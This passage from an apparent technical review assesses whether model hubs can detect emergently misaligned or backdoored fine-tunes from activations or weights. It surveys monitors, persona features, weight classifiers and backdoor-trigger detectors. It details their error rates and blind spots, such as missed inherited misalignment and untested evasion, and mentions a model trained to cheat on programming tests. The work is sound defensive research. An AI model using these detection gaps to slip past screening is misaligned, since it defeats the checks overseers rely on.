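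This result is partly encouraging for a scan, because the direction separated the model that became misaligned from the one that didn't, even though both had seen the same data. But the sign of the shift was not stable. In a second, independent measurement, all the fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model had moved away from the direction, including the misaligned one, though full fine-tuning still scored lowest. A hub that flagged only models with positive projection scores would have missed the misaligned model, so the standardised score should be safer.

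Full fine-tuning is not always safe. Training the same model this way on bad medical advice made about 19% of its answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona direction during that training, the figure rose to about 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random steering did not raise the rate at either size. Nadaf reports Drake and Eberstadt's explanation that training compensates for the steering by pushing the model harder toward the persona. Steering during training is therefore a risky defence, but these results don't show that the finished models would escape a scan.

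### The same attention heads

Models might also share some of the components that produce the direction. Each layer's attention has several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from other tokens. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports datasets. They copied the output of one head at a time from each misaligned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activations toward the misalignment direction at layer 23.

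Of 368 candidate heads, three appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were picked at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. Heads close to layer 23 may have an advantage in this test, which would raise the expected number, though hardly as high as three.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the model was answering:

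| | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were misaligned, from 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Replacing one model's outputs at those heads with another's reproduced 59% to 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

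The experiment doesn't support scanning only the weights of those heads. A head's output can change because earlier layers send it different inputs, even if fine-tuning has hardly changed its own weights. Haseeb and Tahir trained one harmless medical model, and replacing the medical heads barely changed its preferences. But they did not report which heads would rank highest in that model, so the three heads may be the ones that any advice training changes most.

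### Why the weights show less than the activations

Soligo's team had already found that removing the direction from an adapter's weights did much less than removing it from activations. Nadaf found the same contrast in a sharper form. In separate runs, Nadaf trained only the writer matrices and prevented them from changing along the persona subspace. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. When Nadaf allowed changes only along the subspace, the rate was still 11.5%. Training can evidently produce some misalignment by writing directly into the subspace, but it can also produce misalignment without doing so.

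This is probably because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. If a weight change in layer 10 adds a vector perpendicular to v, the layers above can still turn it into a large shift along v by layer 24, even though none of the weight changes points along v.

Editing the weights after training also failed. By size, 0.3% of the weight change lay in the persona subspace, no more than a random subspace would have held, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also removed the subspace entirely from the writer matrices. Steering still began to push the edited model toward misaligned answers at the same dose as before, and when Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the old one. These tests measured the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, not the answers it would write freely.

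Nadaf's summary of the 2025 study gives a cosine of 0.04 between the misalignment direction and the output direction of a rank-1 adapter. Squaring it gives an overlap of 0.0016, compared with about 0.0002 expected by chance. A hub that scans weights by measuring the overlap between ΔW and v may therefore detect a trace of signal, but ordinary differences between fine-tunes could easily hide it.

A hub could instead compare ΔW with the weight changes of known misaligned models. Nadaf built a "write core" of eight directions from the three published models' weight changes, and reports that the fine-tune's update is about a hundred times more concentrated there than chance would predict. This looks more promising, but Nadaf did not build a matching core from harmless fine-tunes as a control. Misaligned adapters could overlap heavily just because they are adapters of the same model. *The Universal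 Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analysed 500 LoRA adapters for ordinary language tasks, all made from one Mistral model, and found that 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in them at every layer.

The write core may not account for much of the misalignment either. Preventing a fine-tune from writing into it reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. On this evidence, a hub using a known direction should look for it in activations. A classifier trained on ΔW would not depend on the two directions agreeing, so these experiments aren't evidence against it.

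### Surface features and different kinds of misalignment

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then appeared to resist the second round of risky training. This happened because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round. If the answers in the harmful and harmless datasets used to find a scan's direction differ in length, the direction could partly encode length.

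Rao's team also tracked how the LoRA matrices changed direction during training. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the onset of misalignment. The team saw a turn near step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and in later rounds they saw many turns whether the model was getting better or worse. The study provides little evidence about scanning finished models, because it compared successive states of one adapter and never measured a misalignment direction. It suggests that movement in an adapter's weights is a poor predictor of behaviour.

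A different difficulty is that misaligned models don't all misbehave in the same way. EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, scores the change in each of its eight behaviours, which include deception and sycophancy, as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. Zero means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Among the 104 fine-tunes, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of those pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception was usually the behaviour that differed most.

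Domingues and colleagues did not measure activations, so their results don't show that the models moved in different directions. But a single direction can capture only what misaligned models have in common, and it may be poor at detecting a model that has mainly become more deceptive. The differences were smaller among the worst models, with similar profiles for five fine-tunes that gave misaligned answers 45% to 48% of the time. A scan along one direction would probably work best on badly misaligned models, which are also the easiest to catch by asking them questions.

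Base models also differ greatly in susceptibility. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models in the group. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the Qwen result reflects the model's design, because their adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. A different fine-tuning method might affect it more. Most of the evidence for a shared direction comes from the older Qwen2.5 family, so a hub would need to check whether newer models become misaligned often enough to justify scanning for it.

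### From causing misalignment to detecting it

Most of these experiments compare the misalignment direction with a random one. This comparison can show that the misalignment direction affects behaviour, but not whether harmless fine-tunes also move along it, which a scan depends on.

One of Nadaf's measurements illustrates the risk. When Nadaf trained the model on a mixture of bad data from four domains, the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by 128 units on average. Training on a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115. Yet the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, and the model trained on harmless data did so only 1.0% of the time. A scan based on those log-probabilities would have given the two models similar scores, even though the log-probability of misaligned answers sounds like a direct measure of misalignment.

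*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* offers a rare test of whether projections onto the misalignment direction predict bad behaviour, although it compares prompts within a model rather than different models. The team paraphrased the standard questions or added random tokens to them, which changed how badly the misaligned models answered. Across six tests, the rank correlation between the projections and those changes ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. Similarity to the training data was a better predictor. The misaligned models behaved worse on prompts that the base model represented as similar to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. A hub that doesn't know an upload's training data cannot choose such prompts deliberately, which is another reason to use varied ones.

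The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Nadaf, Rao's team, Haseeb and Tahir, and Drake and Eberstadt all worked on Qwen2.5, and only Drake and Eberstadt examined full fine-tuning closely. Nadaf's similarity score and the shared heads are each based on three misaligned models, trained on the same three kinds of advice. Even if a scan detected all three, its true detection rate for models of that kind could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence), and the models on a hub will be more varied than these.

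## Trials of screening by activations

A few research teams have tested whether they can distinguish fine-tuned models by their activations. Some compared misaligned models with harmless ones, as a hub would have to. Others only tried to identify the data a model was trained on, which is less useful for screening.

### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They also trained comparison models on secure code and on correct advice in the same subjects. Only the models trained on insecure code or bad advice became broadly misaligned.

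To see what had changed inside the models, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the activation. Almost all the strengths are zero. OpenAI's autoencoder used 64 of its 2.1 million features for each token. Because so few are active at once, researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

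The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen from the original model across nine misaligned models. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The most effective had ranked tenth by increase in strength. It responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

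The rise in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. This is close to the test a hub needs, because the harmless models were trained on the same subjects as the misaligned ones. But there were only nine harmless datasets. If each counts as one case, the false positive rate could still be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). The team had also chosen the feature using misaligned models from the same experiment, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones. Unrelated prompts from a general instruction dataset separated the models less well than the misalignment prompts did.

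The feature's activation also rose in models that passed the standard misalignment test. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment, but it was more likely than a comparison model to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. A hub that judged its scan by the standard test would count all these detections as false positives, though at least the cheating model deserved further examination.

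Fine-tuning on human-written answers made the models slightly incoherent, and the judge counted some of their garbled answers as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature hardly rose. So the feature does not seem to respond to a general loss of quality. However, a screen that uses the feature may still flag a model after someone has repaired it. When Wang and colleagues retrained an insecure-code model on correct health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level.

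All of this relied on prompts already known to reveal the problem. As a check, the team reranked the features using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd. Someone who knew nothing about emergent misalignment could have found them by reading through the top 100 features. This would help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can see their data, but a hub usually can't see the data used to fine-tune the models it hosts.

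A smaller replication on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found similar features after training on bad medical advice, including ones for villains, cruelty and manipulation. Removing ten of them from one layer of each model significantly reduced its misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. The experimenters also compared each misaligned model with one trained on good medical advice. The same features became more active in that model too, less than in the misaligned model but more than the experimenters expected. A hub would therefore have to decide how large a rise in activation is suspicious, and the replication covered too few models to suggest a threshold. The experimenters also measured the rise on the medical questions used in training, which a hub would not have.

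### Finding out what a model has learned

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The method averages the shift in activations that fine-tuning causes on the first few tokens of web text, then interprets that average in two main ways. The first inserts the average shift into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second steers the fine-tuned model with the average shift, which exaggerates whatever the model learned.

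Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the model's training. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. They tested the agent on 33 model organisms: 20 trained on false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six trained to hide a secret word, and one trained to love cats.

| | Clues, five questions | No clues, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
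| Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | 91% | 39% |
| Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) | 30% | 1% |

The agent could question both the fine-tuned model and its base. Even without asking any questions, it earned a grade of 2 or more on 82% of the models by using the clues. The agent did not know the topic or have any training data, so a hub could run the same procedure.

The results on emergent misalignment were weaker. From the clues alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The grading was also lenient for a hub's purposes, because an answer earned a grade of 2 just for naming the subject, such as medicine, which the agent could also have done for a model trained on good medical advice.

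The strength of the trace seems to depend mainly on how narrow the training data was. Unlike training on false facts about cake baking, ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Three harmless image-reading models, which other researchers had specialised in biomedicine, food and satellite images, had faint traces. Mixing unrelated chats into the misaligned models' training data weakened the traces, but the misalignment persisted. A hub that flagged models with strong traces could therefore flag a cake-baking model and miss a misaligned model trained on more varied data.

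The lens could still help a hub investigate models that another scan had flagged. It also works when the exact parent is uncertain. In tests on false-fact models, the agent did about as well with a comparison to the original pre-trained model as with a comparison to the chat version that the team had fine-tuned.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that learns one set of features for the two models together. The method was tried on ten model organisms, including several with emergent misalignment. In all ten, it found features that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering, while the best earlier method of this type did so in six. In the misaligned models, the new method found one feature that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals.

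Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as a failure to find a working feature in a model that has changed, which most people would call a miss. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly found no difference, but a hub needs to know how the method handles harmless fine-tunes, which do differ from their base models. The method also trains a new network on about 200 million tokens for every model it examines, so it is poorly suited to screening thousands of uploads.

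### Persona vectors and false positives

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, proposed a simpler measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is also a difference between two averages, and that computing one requires only a plain-language description of a trait.

Nghiem and colleagues measured how well a shift along such a vector predicts emergent misalignment. They rebuilt the "evil" vector for four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the original paper's prompts, and compared it with their own seven-trait monitor. The test data came from 36 LoRA training runs, each with 13 checkpoints (snapshots of the model during training). They counted a checkpoint as misaligned if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints exceeded that threshold.

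For each base model, the team fitted a regression on checkpoints fine-tuned on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mixture with some harmful requests. They then tested it on checkpoints from three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The examiner therefore needed fine-tunes of the same base model with known misalignment rates, but did not need to have seen the new data.

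| What the monitor used | Misaligned checkpoints missed | Harmless checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along the "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Position on the main axis of change | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven main components of the raw shift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the raw shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |

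The persona vector's monitor would score a random misaligned checkpoint higher than a random harmless one about 94% of the time, but its false positive rate is far too high for a hub. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, it would flag about 50 harmless models a day for further testing, compared with four for the seven-trait monitor. A different kind of regression cut the persona vector's false positive rate to 8.4%, but the monitor then missed 14.7% of misaligned checkpoints.

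The sparse autoencoder's poor result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. This autoencoder had 256 features rather than OpenAI's 2.1 million, and nobody had picked out the features that cause misalignment.

The result for the main axis matters more for the idea of a shared direction. Within the space of the seven traits, 78.6% of the variation between training runs lay along a single axis, which mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Harmless fine-tunes also moved along this axis, even though it looks like a misalignment direction. In Llama and Gemma, models trained on school maths moved in almost the same direction as models trained on bad medical advice, only less far. Distance along the axis is not a reliable guide either, since two Llama runs moved equally far but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. The seven-trait monitor could distinguish these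 two runs because it also used the rest of the pattern across the traits.

The monitor performed worse when the team replaced the traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, or with seven random directions. It missed 36.9% of misaligned checkpoints with the unrelated concepts and 43.9% with the random directions.

### How far to trust the 2% figure

The 2.0% false-alarm rate depends on the choice of regression. Nghiem and colleagues tried three kinds on the seven traits. A random forest flagged 2.0% of the harmless checkpoints, and the other two flagged 11.6% and 21.1%. All three had a balanced accuracy of about 71% in cross-validation on the calibration data, so the random forest had not stood out beforehand. A hub that chose the second-best method would have had nearly six times as many false alarms.

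The harmless checkpoints were also not very varied. Of the 251, 156 came from the 12 runs on number sequences, which barely changed the models. These runs, all on one dataset, produced the only finished harmless models in the test. The other 95 checkpoints were early snapshots from runs that later became misaligned. All five false alarms were among these 95, and they are arguably successes because they gave early warning of misalignment.

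A second experiment, with the matched extreme-sports data, provides better evidence. The team trained 12 models on the dangerous advice and 12 on the safe answers. The safe training moved the Llama models 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and the Qwen models 65% as far. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of harmless checkpoints and missed 6.2% of misaligned ones. All the missed checkpoints were borderline, with misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. Each rate came from at most 72 answers, so a single answer could change whether a checkpoint counted as misaligned.

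This is the strongest evidence so far that activations can separate misaligned fine-tunes from harmless ones on the same subject. But together the two experiments tested the monitor on harmless models from only two datasets, while a hub's uploads include translation models, role-play characters, coding assistants and much else.

The monitor's performance also depends on which kinds of misaligned model are in its calibration data. Without the bad medical advice in that data, it missed 85% of the misaligned medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In a later analysis with more calibration data, leaving out every dataset of harmful advice raised the miss rate on advice models only to 7.6%. Leaving out the extreme sports data as well raised it to 68%. The monitor can apparently detect a new kind of bad data if its calibration data includes enough misaligned examples of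 some other kind.

Even training on harmless data can produce models that a monitor misses. Training on school maths pushed nine Mistral checkpoints over the 6% threshold, and a monitor calibrated without the maths data missed all nine. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on unpopular tastes had a rate of 5.88%, so it would have counted as harmless under the same rule. A hub's measured error rates will depend partly on the threshold it chooses.

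Differences in training method cause further errors. A monitor calibrated on LoRA adapters missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints among fully fine-tuned versions of the same base models. It still ranked the models well, so a lower threshold would probably catch many of the missed checkpoints. A hub could set separate thresholds for adapters and full weights, though an uploader may merge an adapter into the full weights before posting. For longer training runs, the monitor also had to use the number of training steps, which a hub often won't know.

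The monitor failed to detect models that were misaligned before the fine-tuning began, and recalibrating it did not produce a reliable balance between misses and false alarms. This failure would be the hardest for a hub to fix. People on hubs often fine-tune other people's fine-tunes, so a misaligned model could pass the problem on to derivatives that the scan then misses, even if nobody tries to conceal it. Nghiem and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection.

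## Trials of screening by weights

A hub that scanned only weights would not have to run the models people upload. The experiments on shared directions were discouraging about searching the weights for the misalignment direction found in activations. A misaligned model's weight change barely overlapped with that direction, and editing the direction out of the weights did little. But a hub can also compare an uploaded model's weight change with those of other models, or train a classifier on many weight changes. Researchers have tried both, though mostly to find faults other than emergent misalignment.

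### Comparing weight changes with each other

The method closest to the hub's problem uses contrastive weight vectors. Its inventors start from a base model and make two opposed fine-tunes. For the first, they instruct the base model to show a trait, such as being evil, and record its answers to simple questions. For the second, they instruct it to show the opposite trait. They then train one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving the instructions out, so that each copy learns to show its trait without being told to. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, strung together into long lists, the weight vector for the trait is

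w = θ₊ − θ₋

Like a benign control, the subtraction removes what both copies learned. Suppose that one copy's weights changed by c + m and the other's by c − m, where c is what both learned, such as the format of the answers, and m is the trait. Then w = (c + m) − (c − m) = 2m.

The score for a derivative is the cosine between its own weight change and w:

score = (ΔW · w) / (|ΔW| |w|)

where ΔW covers all the matrices that fine-tuning changed. The inventors calculated this score for models fine-tuned on emergent-misalignment datasets and for models fine-tuned on control datasets. With a few exceptions, the cosine with an "evil" vector showed which models had trained on the misalignment data. Nobody had to find a prompt on which the models misbehaved. The team built some of the evil vectors from the misalignment datasets themselves and one from questions about personality. The second kind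 would suit a hub better, because the hub could make it without guessing what bad data an uploader might have used.

Adding the vector w to a model's weights also made the model either more or less sycophantic, and in several tests this effect carried over to unfamiliar questions better than the effect of activation steering did. So w seems to capture something about the trait and not just a side effect of the training recipe.

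This is the most direct evidence that weights alone can reveal emergent misalignment, but it is limited. A few exceptions among research models could mean thousands of errors among 151,448 Qwen derivatives. The inventors doubted that a single, possibly unreliable number would be much use in practice. They also expected the method to fail on a model whose misbehaviour comes from its reasoning while it answers, not from a persona that training strengthened.

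The calculation takes little compute for LoRA adapters. The dot product of two updates, s₁B₁A₁ and s₂B₂A₂, is s₁s₂ times the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two small matrices, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ. For rank-32 adapters, each has 1,024 entries. The result also doesn't depend on how the uploader split the update between B and A. This split is arbitrary, because infinitely many pairs of B and A produce the same update. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) warn in *W2T* that a classifier trained on the raw B and A matrices may learn the split instead of the update. They first converted every adapter to a standard form, and could then predict adapters' attributes and performance from the weights.

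A cosine has a sign, unlike the overlap between singular vectors, and an experiment on preference training shows how much the sign can matter. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. A control model trained on the same pairs with the preferences reversed in a random half, leaving no consistent preference to learn. A third model learned the real preferences from a mostly different sample of pairs.

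The strongest 16 output directions of the first model's update overlapped by 0.28 with those of the third model and by 0.27 with those of the control, so this measure did not separate the model with the same preferences from the one with none. Cosine similarity did separate them. The third model's update had a cosine of 0.084 with the first model's and 0.001 with the control's. Even 0.084 is small, so a hub would have to compare such cosines with those of harmless fine-tunes rather than with 1.

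Altaf also found that updates from unrelated training data share many of their strongest directions. Instruction data, Wikipedia articles and computer code produced overlaps of 0.20 to 0.22 in the Qwen model, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for random directions. Similarly, in the main comparison in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), the updates from useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than either did with the update from alignment training. Almost any fine-tuning seems to use these strongest directions. A hub that flagged an upload because its singular vectors resembled those of known bad models would probably flag many harmless models too.

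Nadaf's measurements suggest that a hub could not replace model organisms with a gradient calculated from written examples of misaligned and aligned answers. This gradient is the change in weights that would most quickly favour the misaligned answers, and the hub would score each upload by how well its ΔW lines up with it. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with such a gradient, but the first step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233. The finished weight changes of the three published misaligned models lined up five to seven times less well than the first insecure-code step, so the score would have ranked the harmless chat step above all three.

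### Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested a classifier on adapters whose training had made them worse. The study's 38 adapters all modified the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten were healthy, trained to imitate good answers. Eight were trained with DPO on reversed harmlessness preferences, which taught the model to favour the more harmful answer, and six with DPO on reversed helpfulness preferences. Most of the rest were trained with other methods.

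For each adapter, Paul calculated the size of ΔW in every layer, how concentrated its singular values were, and how closely its strongest output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these numbers separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

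The classifier may have reached its perfect score by detecting the training method rather than the harm, because every healthy adapter was trained by imitation and none of the altered ones were. Many developers use DPO with ordinary preferences, but Paul had no healthy DPO adapters, so the results don't show how those would score.

The comparison between the two kinds of reversed preference avoids this problem because both used DPO with identical settings. It also gave an AUC of 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. Within each kind, the adapters shared a random seed and a training set size of 200 examples and differed mainly in how long Paul trained them, so the test adapters were probably very similar to the training ones.

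Paul then measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful instructions. The adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, however, so the correlation doesn't show that the score measured degrees of harm. The adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored close to 1, although they complied only 15.3% of the time. The classifier therefore couldn't distinguish a dangerous adapter from an unhelpful one unless Paul trained it specifically to do that.

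A classifier trained on DPO adapters failed completely on adapters made in another way. Paul built ten without any training, by writing a steering direction straight into the LoRA matrices, and the classifier scored every one of them lower than any DPO adapter. This shows that a classifier can be confident and wrong about a method missing from its training set. How it would score a working harmful model is still unknown, because these ten models could only produce incoherent text. Paul suggests calibrating a separate detector for each training method, but a hub often won't know which method an uploader used.

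Paul also reports that the strongest directions in ΔW were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separated the adapters' activations, with a cosine of at most 0.098, and takes this as a sign that the two signals are independent. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the adapters changed only query and value matrices. These matrices take their input from the residual stream, where the activations were measured, but their output directions do not lie in it.

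### Watching for unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan get better results on backdoors with their monitor, which needs no examples of bad models. It flags any input whose cosine with one of the monitored directions falls outside the range seen so far in ordinary conversations.

The trials covered nine combinations of training method and trigger, including LoRA adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each model would comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret trigger. In seven of the nine combinations, the monitor flagged at least 99.8% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations. On five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, it detected 98.7% to 100% of triggered requests. A simple measure of how far activations had moved from those of the base model detected between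 11.5% and 97.4% at a similar false positive rate.

These figures are rates for inputs, not for uploaded models. A harmless model also receives a few unusual inputs, so a flag does not show that the model has a backdoor. The monitor would suit a company that runs somebody else's model and wants to stop individual requests. A hub that doesn't run its uploads has no traffic for the monitor to learn from.

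The method can require a lot of traffic. If the ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along one direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions at 20 per writer, so about 256,000 inputs would guarantee a rate below 1%, although fewer may be enough, judging by the measured rates.

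In the weakest result, on one LoRA model with several triggers, the monitor caught only 66.7% of the triggered answers. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so their effect fell within the monitor's normal range. They got a much better result with different words. Broad misalignment could cause the same problem, because a broadly misaligned model may give bad answers to ordinary questions without any trigger. Those answers would then be part of the traffic that defines the normal range, and the monitor would probably miss them.

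The same directions can help an investigator find out what a model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three widely used chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in the Qwen model but for only one or two in each of the others. When the team asked for texts in which emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. However, one model had no direction that reflected political content, even though such content made up a few percent of its training data. An investigator could therefore easily miss a change in character that affects only a few answers in a hundred.

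### Backdoored adapters

The classifier that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built from 20 statistics classifies whole adapters, which is what a hub needs. They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one on 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones, which reacted either to the rare token "cf" or to the phrase "Important update:". The trigger appeared in 1% to 5% of the backdoored adapters' training examples. None of the three classifiers made an error when tested on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones per family.

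Even with no false positives among 50 harmless adapters, the true false positive rate could be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a hub would wrongly flag nearly 12 of 200 new Qwen derivatives a day and about 8,800 of the existing ones. Pooling the harmless adapters from all three families lowers the upper limit to about 2%, assuming the three detectors are equally good.

Even those limits apply only to adapters like the ones tested. The team made every adapter itself, normally at rank 16 and in only the 21st layer, so the test included none made by outsiders using different methods. The harmless test adapters came from four datasets that were also used to calibrate the detectors, though with different examples. When the team varied the layer, backdoored adapters were much harder to separate from harmless ones in early layers than in late ones.

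The statistics that revealed the backdoors also differed between model families. The best single type of statistic for Llama was kurtosis, with an average AUC of 0.979, while for Gemma it was the entropy of the singular values, at 0.823. The size of ΔW was a poor indicator for every family. Because of these differences, a hub would have to train several hundred adapters for each base model it covered.

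Several of the statistics measure how concentrated the update is, and Altaf's experiments suggest that these could cause false alarms. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. The scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates. The strongest direction held 9% of the update's total squared size in one model and 21% in the other, compared with 4% and 8% for instructions. Altaf changed all the weights instead of training adapters, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But an uploader who trained on badly formatted text could plausibly produce a harmless adapter with a concentrated update.

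Altaf also found that a published OLMo model shared no ancestry with the released version of its supposed base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, while true parent and child models usually scored 0.99 or more. Yet the difference between the two unrelated models was about as concentrated as a real fine-tuning update. A hub that works from full weights should therefore check the cosine first, because the singular values may look normal even if it subtracts the wrong base model.

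### Identifying the subject of an image adapter

Some people train LoRA adapters for image-generation models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and moderators at model hubs can't test a suspect adapter by generating images, because doing so may be illegal. In July 2026, Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether moderators could check an adapter's weights instead (*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). They trained only harmless adapters, on subjects such as birds, landscapes and synthetic faces of different apparent ages. For misalignment, their results are evidence only about the method of screening by weights.

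For each matrix the adapter changes, the team kept only the strongest output direction, u₁. They joined these vectors across layers and trained a logistic regression on them to predict the adapter's subject. Their main benchmark had 957 adapters in seven categories. For comparison, they tested an activation probe, which ran each adapter from 1,024 random starting points without a prompt and classified the activations from the middle of the network. The table gives AUCs averaged over the categories.

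| | Strongest direction in the weights | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Screening by weights worked about as well as screening by activations and didn't require running the model. Combining the two raised the first figure to as much as 0.995, so each method apparently catches some adapters that the other misses. A hub might use the same combination for language models, using the weight score to choose which uploads get an activation scan.

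The experiment controlled for spurious cues better than Paul's did. Africa and colleagues varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random, and a classifier trained to predict those settings from u₁ did no better than chance. The direction of the update also mattered more than its size, which gave an AUC of only 0.850. Since the classifier compares the same matrix across adapters, it doesn't need output directions that lie in the residual stream, and it can use matrices that read from the stream as well as those that write to it. A misalignment classifier of this design could therefore in principle catch models with changes only in their query and value matrices, which a direct comparison with v would miss.

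The team also applied its detector for apparent age to 627 adapters on unrelated subjects, a test that most studies of backdoors lack. The detector assigned none of them to an age group with a probability above 0.7, which puts the true error rate below about 0.5% for subjects of that kind. The team also tried a method without labels, which flagged adapters that differed from a reference set. When the reference set contained only the other subjects, the method picked out texture and scene adapters well, but it was no better than chance at picking out the whole group of age adapters. If misalignment behaves the same way, a hub can't expect to find it by looking for outliers and will need model organisms.

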